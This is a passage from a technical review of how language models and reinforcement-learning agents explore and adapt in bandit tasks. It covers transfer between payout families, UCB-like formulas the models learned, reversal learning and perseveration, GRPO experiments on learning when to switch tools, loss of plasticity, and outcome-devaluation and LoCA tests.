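- **Raw reward.** The model received the payout of the arm it chose. This is the quantity it should maximise, but a good choice often pays badly by chance.
- **Scaled regret.** The model received 1 for the best arm, 0 for the worst, and something in between for the others, based on their true means. If the means are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, choosing the middle arm always gives 0.5. The experimenter knows the true means in a simulation, but the model never sees them.
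- **Matching UCB.** The model received 1 if it chose the same arm as UCB would have chosen from the same history, and 0 otherwise. It was free to reason however it liked.
- **Worked examples.** The model learned to reproduce about 32,000 written solutions, each of which calculated UCB's value for every arm and then picked the highest. This is supervised learning, while the other three use reinforcement learning.

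The table covers models trained and tested on Gaussian bandits. It shows the share of 300 pulls that went to the best arm and the number of test episodes, out of 64, with a suffix failure, meaning the model never chose the best arm in the second half of the episode.

| Training signal | 7B: best arm | 7B: suffix failures | 3B: best arm | 3B: suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0 | 33% | 8 |
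| Raw reward | 80% | 3 | 49% | 5 |
| Scaled regret | 81% | 4 | 57% | 1 |
| Matching UCB | 86% | 6 | 71% | 11 |
| Worked examples | 81% | 4 | 81% | 6 |

On the same machines, UCB pulled the best arm 81% of the time and had 3 suffix failures. A greedy algorithm, which always chose the arm with the highest average payout so far, pulled the best arm 72% of the time and had 16 suffix failures. Each row seems to describe a single trained model, so small differences mean little.

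Every signal improved the average for both model sizes, though the smaller model gained much less from the first two. The researchers think this is because it is hard to work out which choices in a long episode led to later rewards. The smaller model learned much more with a teacher.

Training also made the larger model's results more extreme. Before training, the share of pulls on the best arm had a roughly bell-shaped distribution across episodes. Afterwards, the model almost always chose the best arm in some episodes and hardly ever did in others. Average reward doesn't reveal this kind of difference. The greedy algorithm averaged 1.01 per pull, the same as the two 7B models trained on raw reward and scaled regret, even though it had 16 failures.

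The short training horizon may be partly responsible. Abandoning an arm that is better by 0.3 loses at most 15 in reward over 50 pulls but up to 90 over 300. Chen and colleagues also discounted later rewards by 5% per pull when training on raw reward and scaled regret, so a reward 20 pulls away counted only 36% as much as an immediate one. The short horizon and the discounting both make exploration less valuable in training than in a 300-pull test.

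### Transfer between Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits

*When Greedy Wins* claims "robust generalization" to longer episodes and across bandit families in its abstract. Its detailed results support this much better for some training signals than for others. Those results are mostly box plots of regret. The tables of best-arm frequency and suffix failures cover only models trained and tested on Gaussian bandits, so it isn't clear how often a model abandons the best arm when the bandit family changes.

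Models trained to match UCB kept their regret low when they were trained on Gaussian bandits and tested on Bernoulli ones, or the reverse. Models trained on worked examples transferred well from Gaussian to Bernoulli bandits, but those trained on Bernoulli bandits failed on every Gaussian test. Models trained on raw reward or scaled regret remained competitive on average, but they transferred less well and their worst episodes varied more.

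The odd-and-even-arm test showed the same pattern, probably for the same reason. UCB uses the same formula for every payout family, so a model that imitates it has little to adapt. The models trained on raw reward and scaled regret had to learn their own rules, and calling them "robust" seems too strong.

Changing the noise while keeping the payouts Gaussian also gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues raised the variance of the payouts from 1 to 3 and spread the arms' means out to match, which enlarges the payouts without making the best arm harder to find. The trained models coped with this, but they did badly when the payouts became noisier and the means stayed between 0 and 1. With a variance of 5, telling two typical arms apart takes more than 50 times as many pulls as in training. Models that had learned to commit early now committed much too early, as the earlier two-lever calculation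 predicted for a policy that learns from low-noise rewards. The model trained on raw reward had a slight advantage in this noisier setting.

### Arithmetic with negative rewards

The Bernoulli-trained model that learned from worked examples failed on Gaussian bandits because it had not been trained on UCB calculations with negative numbers, a problem that has little to do with exploration. Payouts of 0 and 1 never have a negative average, but about half the arms in the Gaussian bandits have negative means. On these bandits, the model made mistakes in simple addition and then often did not use its own results.

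Chen and colleagues measured how often the model picked an arm other than the one it had given the highest value, first on Gaussian bandits with a variance of 3 and again after lowering or raising the arms' means by 1. The middle column below follows from the bell curve that the means are drawn from.

| Change to every arm's mean | Arms with a negative mean | Choices that contradict the model's own calculation |
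|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 1 | 72% | 89% |
| None | 50% | 78% |
| Raised by 1 | 28% | 44% |

Adding a constant to every payout doesn't change which arm is best, so the differences between the rows must come from the numbers themselves. A model that picked one of the five arms at random would contradict its calculation 80% of the time, so on the unchanged machines the calculation had almost no influence on the choice.

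The Gaussian-trained model was trained on both positive and negative numbers, and its choices still agreed with UCB's on all the test families. The range of numbers in training apparently mattered more than the payout family. The Bernoulli-trained model had high regret because training had damaged its arithmetic, although the regret alone could suggest that its strategy was suited to a different kind of bandit. Chen and colleagues suggest mixing mathematical problems into the training data.

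### A formula that can abandon an arm for good

The UCB-like formula that the 7B model learned on Gaussian bandits appeared in 98% of its written reasoning. UCB and the learned formula give an arm these values:

$$\text{UCB: } \; Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{Learned: } \; Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\log (N+1)}{N}}$$

Here $Q$ is the arm's average reward, $N$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, $t$ is the total number of pulls on all arms, and $C$ controls how much the agent explores. The learned formula has $N+1$ where UCB has $t$, so an arm's bonus doesn't grow while the agent pulls other arms.

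Suppose arm A has a true mean of 0.7 and arm B has a true mean of 0.4, with a noise variance of 1. The agent's first two pulls of A average −0.5, which is bad luck that happens about 4% of the time. From then on it pulls B, whose average stays at 0.4. With $C = 1$, the value the model used in its reasoning, the formulas give:

| Total pulls | A's value under UCB | A's value under the learned formula | B's value (UCB / learned) |
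|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| 26 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| 300 | (A has had more pulls) | 0.24 | – / 0.54 |

After 26 pulls, UCB rates A above B and tries A again. Under the learned formula, A's value stays at 0.24. B's value falls as its bonus shrinks, but it can't fall below B's average of 0.4. Unless that average drops below 0.24, the agent never returns to A and loses 0.3 on every pull.

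The teacher in this experiment was itself rather greedy because it used $C = 0.5$. In the same example, it wouldn't try A again until about pull 1,160, long after the 300-pull test ended. This probably helps explain why the teacher also had suffix failures. It also means the tests were too short to show the full difference between the two formulas.

The model trained on Bernoulli bandits arrived at a simpler formula, $Q + C/\sqrt{N}$, with the same weakness. With $C = 1$, this is the UCB baseline that Lee and colleagues used for DPT. Researchers can evidently arrive at it too if they choose a bonus by its results in runs of limited length.

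A model rewarded for matching UCB can learn a different rule, partly because choosing the arm with the highest average matches UCB most of the time. Along UCB's own runs, that rule would give the same choice for 83% of the first 50 pulls and 95% of all 300. UCB explores too rarely for those pulls to contribute much to the training reward. Early in training, the model's reasoning included the correct formula, but the model often got the logarithms and square roots wrong. Chen and colleagues suspect that the resulting bad choices led training to discourage the model from using the formula.

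The written formula predicts the model's choices better than the real UCB formula does, but it doesn't fully describe them, because the model makes many numerical errors. In one printed example, the model calculates a bonus of 0.549 for an arm with two pulls, where its formula gives 0.741, apparently because it left out the square root. When its choice differs from its formula, it picks the arm with the highest average more than 86% of the time, so its behaviour is probably even greedier than the formula.

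### Imitation and reward in other language models

*EVOLvE*, by Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), also shows the advantage of a teacher. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on the choices UCB made in 50 runs on 0-or-1 bandits, then tested the model on 16 kinds of bandit, half of which had Gaussian payouts. They measured its win rate, the share of comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward over 30 runs. Fine-tuning on the harder of two training sets raised the win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%, compared with 90.6% for UCB.

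These figures combine the two payout families. If the fine-tuned model had won every comparison on 0-or-1 bandits and none on Gaussian ones, its win rate would have been 50%. To reach 65.6%, it must have won at least 31% of its comparisons on Gaussian bandits, which it had never seen in fine-tuning. But a win rate depends on the competitors and doesn't show how much reward the model lost.

The harder training set, with 20 arms and small differences between them, gave better results than the easier one, with five arms and large differences (65.6% against 54.5%). This looks like the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because UCB provides a clear answer to copy at every step, however close the arms are, while a network trained on reward gets a weaker signal when the arms are close. But the sets also differed in ways other than difficulty, which may have affected the results.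 The harder set contained 50,000 pulls and listed every past result, while the easier one contained 15,000 and gave the model the averages and bonuses that UCB had calculated. Nie and colleagues still found that fine-tuning on the easier set helped on hard bandits with 20 arms, where the win rate was 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for the original model with a summary of its results.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, trained Gemma 2 models on reward instead. Their main comparison trains and tests on Gaussian bandits, so it is weak evidence about transfer between families, but it helps explain what reward training changes. On ten-armed bandits, the original model with 2 billion parameters tried only 40% of the arms in 50 pulls. Training increased the number it tried by 12% and lowered its regret. Adding 1 to the reward during training each time the model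 tried a new arm worked better, and increased the share of arms it tried from 50% to 70%.

In *When Greedy Wins*, by contrast, training made the 7B model explore less, but that model had explored more to begin with. The untrained 7B Qwen model chose the arm with the highest average in only 49% of its first 50 pulls, and training on raw reward raised this to 78%. The 3B model started at 86%, and the same training lowered it to 81%. Reward training seems to push a model towards the amount of exploration that earns the most reward in its training episodes, so whether it explores more or less afterwards depends on how much it explored before.

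Schmied and colleagues also found that when they wrote artificial histories in which one arm appeared repeatedly, the 2-billion-parameter model tended to choose that arm again regardless of its payouts. Training reduced the share of such choices from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but the tendency remained stronger in histories with many. An arm that used to be the best will usually be the most frequent one in an agent's history, so this tendency could lead the agent to keep choosing it after its payouts had fallen.

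Models sometimes calculated the right choice but didn't make it. Schmied and colleagues asked the untrained Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters to calculate UCB's values and act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and the best of the arms it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). The Bernoulli-trained Qwen model also ignored its calculations, though many of them were wrong. Correct reasoning on a new payout family is therefore weak evidence that a model will adapt to it, and an experimenter has to check the model's choices as well.

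All the language models in these three studies date from 2024. No published experiment seems to have trained a 2026 model on one payout family and tested it on another. The 2026 bandit studies described earlier, *Semantic Bandits* and *Failing to Explore*, measure how well newer models explore, not whether training on one set of payouts carries over to another.

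## What happens when payouts change during a run?

The bandits in the last section kept the same payouts for a whole episode. If the payouts change halfway through, the agent has to stop relying on evidence that was correct when it was collected. Psychologists study this problem with reversal learning. A person or animal repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which pays more often, and partway through, the two payout rates swap without warning. People and animals typically change their choice several trials after the swap, according to *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025). Continuing to choose the old option after the evidence favors the other one is called perseveration.

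Some delay is sensible, because a good option also fails sometimes. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2, and the agent knows that the arms may swap but not when. Let $b$ be its belief that B is now the better arm, and let $h$ be the chance of a swap before each pull. If the agent pulls A and gets nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.8\,\tilde{b}}{0.8\,\tilde{b} + 0.2\,(1-\tilde{b})}, \qquad \tilde{b} = b + h(1-2b)$$

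The second formula allows for a swap since the last pull. The first then multiplies the odds that B is better by four, because A fails four times as often when it is the worse arm. With one swap per 50 pulls on average ($h = 0.02$), an agent that has just had a long run of successes on A updates as follows:

| Failures in a row | Belief that B is now better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 34% |
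| 3 | 68% |

Both arms are equally informative here, so the agent should switch as soon as its estimated probability of a swap passes 50%, which takes three failures. If swaps happen only once in 1,000 pulls, that takes five failures.

An agent that assumes payouts never change does far worse than one that allows for swaps. After 50 pulls of A with 40 successes and 10 failures, it needs 30 more failures than successes before it rates the two arms equally. Once the arms have swapped, A fails on 80% of pulls, so failures outnumber successes by an average of 0.6 per pull. This agent therefore needs about 50 pulls and loses about 30 in reward. The agent that allows for swaps needs fewer than five pulls on average and loses about 3.

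Forgetting old evidence only lowers reward when a machine's payouts are fixed, so training a network only on such machines does not favor a rule that adapts faster to changes.

### A network trained on slow and fast change

In one of their 2016 experiments, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always summed to 1 and jumped at random times. The jumps were rare in some episodes and frequent in others, and only the network's rewards indicated which kind of episode it was in.

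The right response to a failure differs between the two kinds of episode. A simple way to describe it is the Rescorla–Wagner rule from psychology, which keeps an estimate $V$ of each option's value and updates it after every reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how quickly new rewards replace old ones in the estimate. An estimate of 0.8 falls below 0.5 after one failure if $\alpha = 0.5$, but only after five if $\alpha = 0.1$. A high rate suits an episode where payouts jump often, and a low rate suits one where most failures are bad luck.

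With its weights frozen, the trained network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best single learning rate (0.5). The researchers then fitted Rescorla–Wagner models to the network's choices in blocks of ten episodes. Models whose learning rate could differ between blocks fitted better, and the fitted rate was higher in the blocks with frequent jumps. Letting the rate vary didn't improve the fit to the fixed-rate learner's choices, so the fitting procedure wasn't creating the effect. Adding a parameter for unexplained choices improved the fit to the network's choices further, so the network wasn't following the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly.

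This is good evidence that in-context adaptation can include adjusting how fast to adapt. But both speeds of change occurred in training, so it doesn't show how the network would respond to a third speed, or how a network trained on fixed payouts would respond to any change. The comparison algorithms were also at a disadvantage. UCB assumes fixed payouts, and this version of Thompson sampling allowed for change but assumed the same rate in every episode. An algorithm that estimated the rate from its rewards would have been a stronger comparison.

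### How old evidence gets in the way

After a reversal, the agent's history contains both old and new evidence, and the agent has to work out which still applies. Run and Ding, whose July 2026 survey covers in-context learning in changing environments, point out that a test doesn't measure this ability if the experimenter clears the history when the task changes.

The survey lists seven ways in which a frozen policy can fail here and suggests a test for each:

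| Failure | What goes wrong | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Stale imitation | The agent copies choices that earned high rewards before the change | Add old successful runs to the history after the change |
| Context inertia | A long old history outweighs the new evidence | Vary the length of the old history and keep the new evidence the same |
| Mode collapse | The agent behaves the same way in several different situations | Score each situation separately and see which ones the agent confuses |
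| Retrieval contamination | A memory search returns runs that look similar but no longer apply | Compare a search by similarity with one that also filters out invalid runs |
| Compression loss | A summary of the history leaves out the signs of a change | Summarize only the older history and keep recent events in full |
| Action mismatch | The agent acts as if each action still had its old effect | Reorder, disable or rescale the actions at a known point |
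| Over-forgetting | The agent discards history that later becomes useful again | Bring back an earlier situation and time the recovery |

These tests are still proposals, but the arithmetic above suggests how to interpret the context-inertia test. An agent that assumes fixed payouts needs about 10 pulls to abandon A after 10 pulls of old history, and about 200 after 200. An agent that allows for swaps needs fewer than five once it has settled on A, however long the old history is. A policy whose recovery time grows with the length of the old history is therefore behaving more like the agent that assumes fixed payouts.

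An agent that ignores everything except its last few pulls would pass that test. Run and Ding therefore recommend pairing a case in which the agent should discard old evidence with one in which it should reuse old evidence. For example, a machine could alternate between two sets of payouts. An agent with a very short memory has to relearn each set every time it returns, while a better agent could recognize it after a pull or two.

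They also suggest checking whether the training episodes included cases where previously useful history became misleading and the agent earned more by changing its behaviour. Training on many different tasks isn't enough, because each episode may still involve only one. Wang and colleagues' bandits with changing payouts meet this standard, while a large collection of bandits with fixed payouts doesn't.

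An agent may handle a change badly even when it knows about it. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, on sequences of text games that share a hidden pattern, such as bandits in which the best arm alternates. The models sometimes performed worse with a full description of the pattern than with a vaguer prompt. In the alternating bandits, one error was to commit to a single arm. Since the description told the models about the change, that error came from failing to act on it.

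Training can help a model use its history. Mittal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on either single games or sequences of ten. Across six kinds of game, training on sequences gave 39% more total reward on average than training on single games, and 26% more when the hidden patterns weren't in the training data. But the training games didn't include bandits, and the hidden rule stayed the same throughout each sequence. The training therefore mostly rewarded the model for accumulating evidence, not for discarding outdated evidence as it must when payouts reverse.

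### Models trained to imitate people

Some of the clearest failures on reversals come from models that didn't learn by maximizing reward. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Its developers proposed using it as a simulated participant so researchers could try out an experiment before running it on people.

Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur could play a reversal task on its own, rather than predict someone else's next choice. The difference is large in this task. Suppose a person chooses A 53 times and then B 47 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. Playing by itself, the same model would repeat its first choice forever.

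In the test, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped after 50 trials. Each model completed 32 runs, with its choices and rewards added to the prompt. Centaur was better than the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model at predicting another player's choices, but when it played alone, it shifted only weakly towards the newly better arm after the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the arm that had been better at first until the end, and in others it chose each arm about half the time, as if at random. The original Llama model shifted more clearly, so in this task fine-tuning on human choices seems to have made the model's own play less adaptive.

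The models had to predict the choices of a simulated player, a Rescorla–Wagner model with a learning rate of 0.5, so the prediction scores don't show how well Centaur predicts people on this task. This doesn't affect the more important result that some runs never responded to 50 trials of changed payouts.

Hou (2026) found a more extreme case in *S1CogBench*, a benchmark of 24 psychology tasks for models that return a choice directly, without written reasoning. One task is a bandit in which the better of two arms reverses several times. Minitaur, a smaller model fine-tuned on the same collection of human choices as Centaur, chose arm F on all 800 trials. It was right on 49% of them because F was the better arm about half the time. Judged by its average score alone, it would have looked like a model that was guessing.

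Minitaur's internal preference did change. The probability it gave to F ranged from 0.56 to 0.93, so F was always the more likely choice. The benchmark evidently executed the more likely choice every time, since sampling from those probabilities would have selected the other arm dozens of times. Sampling would also have shown the model what the other arm paid. The rule that turned probabilities into choices therefore partly caused the failure, and an experimenter should test more than one such rule before attributing the failure to the network.

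Three other models recovered. The table shows how often they chose the new best arm just after a reversal and somewhat later.

| Model | First five trials | Trials 15–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 36.7% | 85.0% |
| Intern-Decision | 42.0% | 91.3% |
| Nox | 55.3% | 82.7% |

Four more models were still at 43% to 55% in the later window, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Intern-Decision started from Qwen3.5-4B, one of those four, so its additional training in making structured choices probably helped. But the results cover only ten runs and include no human players for comparison.

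Of the agents discussed so far in this section, only Wang and colleagues' network certainly learned a changing bandit from reward. Centaur and Minitaur learned to reproduce human choices, and their fine-tuning didn't reward them for winning. Hou doesn't report whether Jev, Intern-Decision or Nox learned by reinforcement learning, so their recovery can't be attributed to it. These results therefore shouldn't be read as a comparison of reinforcement learning and imitation.

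S1CogBench also shows that a model can make few perseveration errors without adapting well. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the correct rule changes. Llama 3.1 made perseveration errors, repeating the previous wrong rule, on 29% of trials, and a model called Laya did so on 15%. But Laya sorted only 25% of the cards correctly, no better than guessing, while Llama sorted 31% correctly. A player who guesses makes few perseveration errors because they rarely stick to any rule, including the correct one.

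### Teaching a model when to switch

To measure how reinforcement learning itself changes a model's tendency to switch, an experimenter needs to know the model's expectations beforehand. Nobody knows how strong these are in an ordinary language model, so Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games that they had generated themselves.

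In each game, the player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. Two tools lie next to each obstacle, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a "changed" world, the key never works and the hammer does. Both kinds of failure look the same to the player, so after a failed attempt it can't tell whether it was unlucky or the rule has changed. If a proportion $\nu$ of chests have changed, the probability that this chest is one of them after $k$ failures with the key is

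$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, $\pi$ is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has only one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$. The hammer is better once $\pi$ exceeds 44%, so the player should switch after two failures, when the hammer has a 57% chance of working and the key 35%.

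The scripted player in the training games switched with probability $\pi(k)$, and the models learned to do the same. The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit. Because of this limit, a model's decision after a few failures was its last chance to win.

One might expect this to make the models more stubborn, since most wins come from using the key. In fact they became more decisive in both directions:

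| Proportion of chests that have changed | Failures so far | Better tool | Chance of switching before | Chance of switching after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

The models' choices no longer matched the Bayesian probabilities, because the reward depended on winning rather than on accurate beliefs. The further training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy, depending on the reward and training settings.

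This training included changed worlds in the same proportion as in the original games, so the models were learning to handle a kind of change they had met many times. The task also differs slightly from a reversal, because a chest stays either normal or changed for the whole game. In both cases, the model must decide how many failures justify giving up on an action that usually works.

#### When switching is too rare to learn

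The researchers then made early switching rarer in the 9 million games. They replaced most of the scripted players with one that switched only after the key had failed four times, which was too late to matter in the later training. The chests didn't change, so the hammer was still the better choice after two failures.

When switches appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures in the games, 21 of 30 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch. When they appeared in at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs did. Training even reduced the original models' small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The key kept working on normal chests, and the models hardly ever tried the hammer on changed ones.

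In the safe-arm example, never exploring was the best policy for the training tasks. In these runs, switching would have earned more reward in training, but the policies didn't learn to switch.

Learning was nearly all or nothing. The researchers tested nine obstacle rules in each of 210 runs. The model learned to switch tools under none of the rules in 138 runs, under all nine in 53, and under some of them in only 19. One model became 93 percentage points more likely to switch under a particular rule, although it had never tried the alternative tool under that rule during training. It had evidently learned the general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures.

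#### Counting successful groups

The training method, GRPO, explains which runs succeed. It has the model attempt the same problem several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. On a changed chest, the model can therefore learn to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins.

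If one attempt at problem $i$ has probability $q_i$ of doing so, the expected number of successful groups is

$$D = \sum_i r\left(1 - (1-q_i)^N\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per group and $r$ is the number of times the model sees each problem. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated $D$ from the original model before any reinforcement learning. Across 400 runs, about 35 expected successful groups gave an even chance of learning to switch. With 10 the chance was about one in ten, and with 80 it was about nine in ten.

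A simplified example shows why the number of groups matters more than the number of attempts. Each standard run had 102,400 attempts, and 5% of chests had changed. Suppose each attempt on a changed chest has a 1.6% chance of switching in time and winning. A run would then have about 82 winning switches, regardless of group size. With groups of 4, the run includes 1,280 changed chests, and about 80 groups would succeed, meaning they contain at least one winning switch. With groups of 256, it includes only 20 changed chests, so at most 20 groups can succeed, though nearly all of them would. In the actual experiment, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, and 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

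Several further tests support the count:

- Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs with groups of 256 from 1 to 10 out of 10.
- With four or eight times as much training, models that had seen a switch in only 1 of 232 decisions learned in 15 of 20 runs. The count had predicted 15.1.
- Dividing the same amount of training into fresh starts made things worse. With no restart 9 of 10 seeds succeeded at least once, but with the training split into eight separate attempts only 3 did.

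The "none of 90" result occurred because the models had too few chances to be rewarded for switching, not because they were incapable of learning to switch. If a policy still doesn't adapt after further training, an experimenter should estimate how often it tries the right action before concluding that it can't learn.

The figure of 35 may not apply to other systems, because lower learning rates raised the threshold two or three times and the models had at most 85 million parameters. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, a language model with ordinary pre-training, on single decisions. Its final version switched after one failure 95% of the time when its existing association between obstacle and tool was weak, and 74% when it was strong. But it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so they couldn't test the count on it.

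### When further training stops working

The puzzle experiment changed the weights, but the rules of the world stayed the same throughout. If payouts change for good and training continues, the policy faces a similar problem, because long training on the old payouts may have made the newly best action very rare. Suppose a policy chooses B with probability $p$, and B now pays $\Delta$ more than A. Under the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the log-odds of choosing B rise at a rate of

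$$2\,\eta\,\Delta\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The rate is close to zero when $p$ is. Reaching an even split takes about 8 times as long from a probability of 1% as from 10%, and about 76 times as long from 0.1%. The network isn't damaged in this case. If the experimenter made it try B more often, it would learn at the normal speed.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn from the data they do receive, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, which Shibhansh Dohare and others published in 2024. They trained networks on long sequences of image-classification tasks and found that standard methods gradually got worse at learning new ones, until a deep network did no better than a shallow one. They found a similar decline in a simulated four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning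 while the floor's friction kept changing.

The decline happens partly because some of the network's units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its combined input is negative. If training pushes a unit so far that its combined input is negative for all the data the network receives, it always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then make no difference, so training has no signal for repairing it. As more units stop responding, fewer remain to learn the next task. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of the least useful units to fresh random values.

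Friction is part of the dynamics, so the robot experiment isn't direct evidence about changing rewards. The more recent puzzle experiment gives some evidence on whether unsuccessful reinforcement learning makes a network harder to teach. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued training models that had failed to learn to switch, 21 of 30 then succeeded, compared with 9 of 10 that started from the original model. That difference could easily be chance, but with only ten runs in one group, the test could also have missed a fairly large loss in the ability to learn. The models that first failed had also been through only one period of training on unchanging rules, whereas loss of plasticity builds up over many changes.

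A direct test could swap the payouts of two arms back and forth while training continues. The task is equally hard after every swap, so if recovery takes longer after the twentieth swap than after the second, the network has become worse at learning or its policy explores too little. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could train the old network and a freshly initialized one on the same recorded choices and rewards. If the old network learns as fast as the new one, recovery slowed because the policy had stopped trying the other arm.

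## Can an agent apply a changed reward to places it has not revisited?

After the rewards of a two-armed bandit are swapped, an agent can learn about the other arm by pulling it. In an environment with many places, a reward change in one place can alter the best action in all the others, most of which the agent may not have revisited since the change. If the agent knows how the places connect, it can work out the new best actions without going back. Psychologists first tested for this ability in rats.

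### Devaluing a food away from the lever

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the other food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the lever's food was sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from an injection that made the rats ill. When the rats could press the lever again, now without it delivering anything, those with an aversion to its food pressed less than the controls.

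The test has to withhold the food. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat could learn to stop pressing from the unpleasant pellets themselves. Without pellets, it can only combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

A model-free agent, which stores a single value for each action, would fail the test. Suppose it has learned that pressing is worth 1. The illness lowers the value of pellets, but the stored value of pressing stays at 1 until the agent presses and gets another pellet. A model-based agent stores what pressing produces separately from what a pellet is worth, so it can recompute the value of pressing at once, like the earlier agent that switched levers when it learned that pears were now rewarded.

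Rats and people can behave in either way. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe how behaviour that is sensitive to devaluation can turn into a habit after long training. In one human experiment they review, people with little training responded to the devaluation, but people with extensive training didn't.

An animal may also keep pressing because the devaluation didn't work. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the controls but went to the food tray less, so the food had evidently lost its value for them.

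Balleine and colleagues found that a change in value can affect one action before another. Their rats had to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. After sucrose was paired with illness once, the rats performed the second action less, but the first did not decline. The first declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again before the test.

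### The Local Change Adaptation test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted this idea for reinforcement learning. Their Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test uses an environment with two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching either one ends the episode and gives a reward, and nothing else does. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside it can't get out and see the rest of the environment.

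| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only inside the boundary around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

The agent trains in phase 1 until its behaviour settles. In phase 2 it can discover that T1 now gives a reward of 1, but it gets no new experience of T2 or of the space in between. It also gets no signal that anything has changed. Training continues throughout, so this tests weight adaptation, with the unusual restriction that all the new data come from one small area.

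When the reward at T1 changes, so does the best route from almost every cell. In van Seijen and colleagues' gridworld, which is 25 cells long and 4 wide, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97. A reward of 4 is worth more than a reward of 2 unless it is at least 23 steps farther away, since 0.97²³ is just under one half. In phase 1, the agent should therefore head for T1 from nearly every cell. Once the reward at T1 drops to 1, by the same calculation, it should head for T2 from nearly every cell outside the boundary.

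The researchers paused training at regular intervals in phase 3 and started the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2. They recorded the fraction $f_i$ of episodes in which it reached T2 within a time limit. LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1 - f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. If an agent is evaluated every 1,000 steps and scores 0, then 0.5, then 1 from then on, its LoCA regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. An agent that worked everything out in phase 2 has a LoCA regret of 0.

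The table compares this with the regret of the same methods when they learned the final task without the first two phases. Sarsa and Q-learning are standard model-free methods. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model and uses it to search for good moves, had achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari games. Mountain Car is a classic task in which a car with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill.

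| Task and method | Regret from scratch (steps) | LoCA regret (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: model with full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
| Gridworld: same, but learning its model more slowly | 78,790 | 0 |
| Gridworld: model, updating only the current cell's value | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Gridworld: Sarsa | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Gridworld: Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Mountain Car: Sarsa | 12,550 | 7,300 |
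| Mountain Car: MuZero, best setting | 15,210 | 2,240 |

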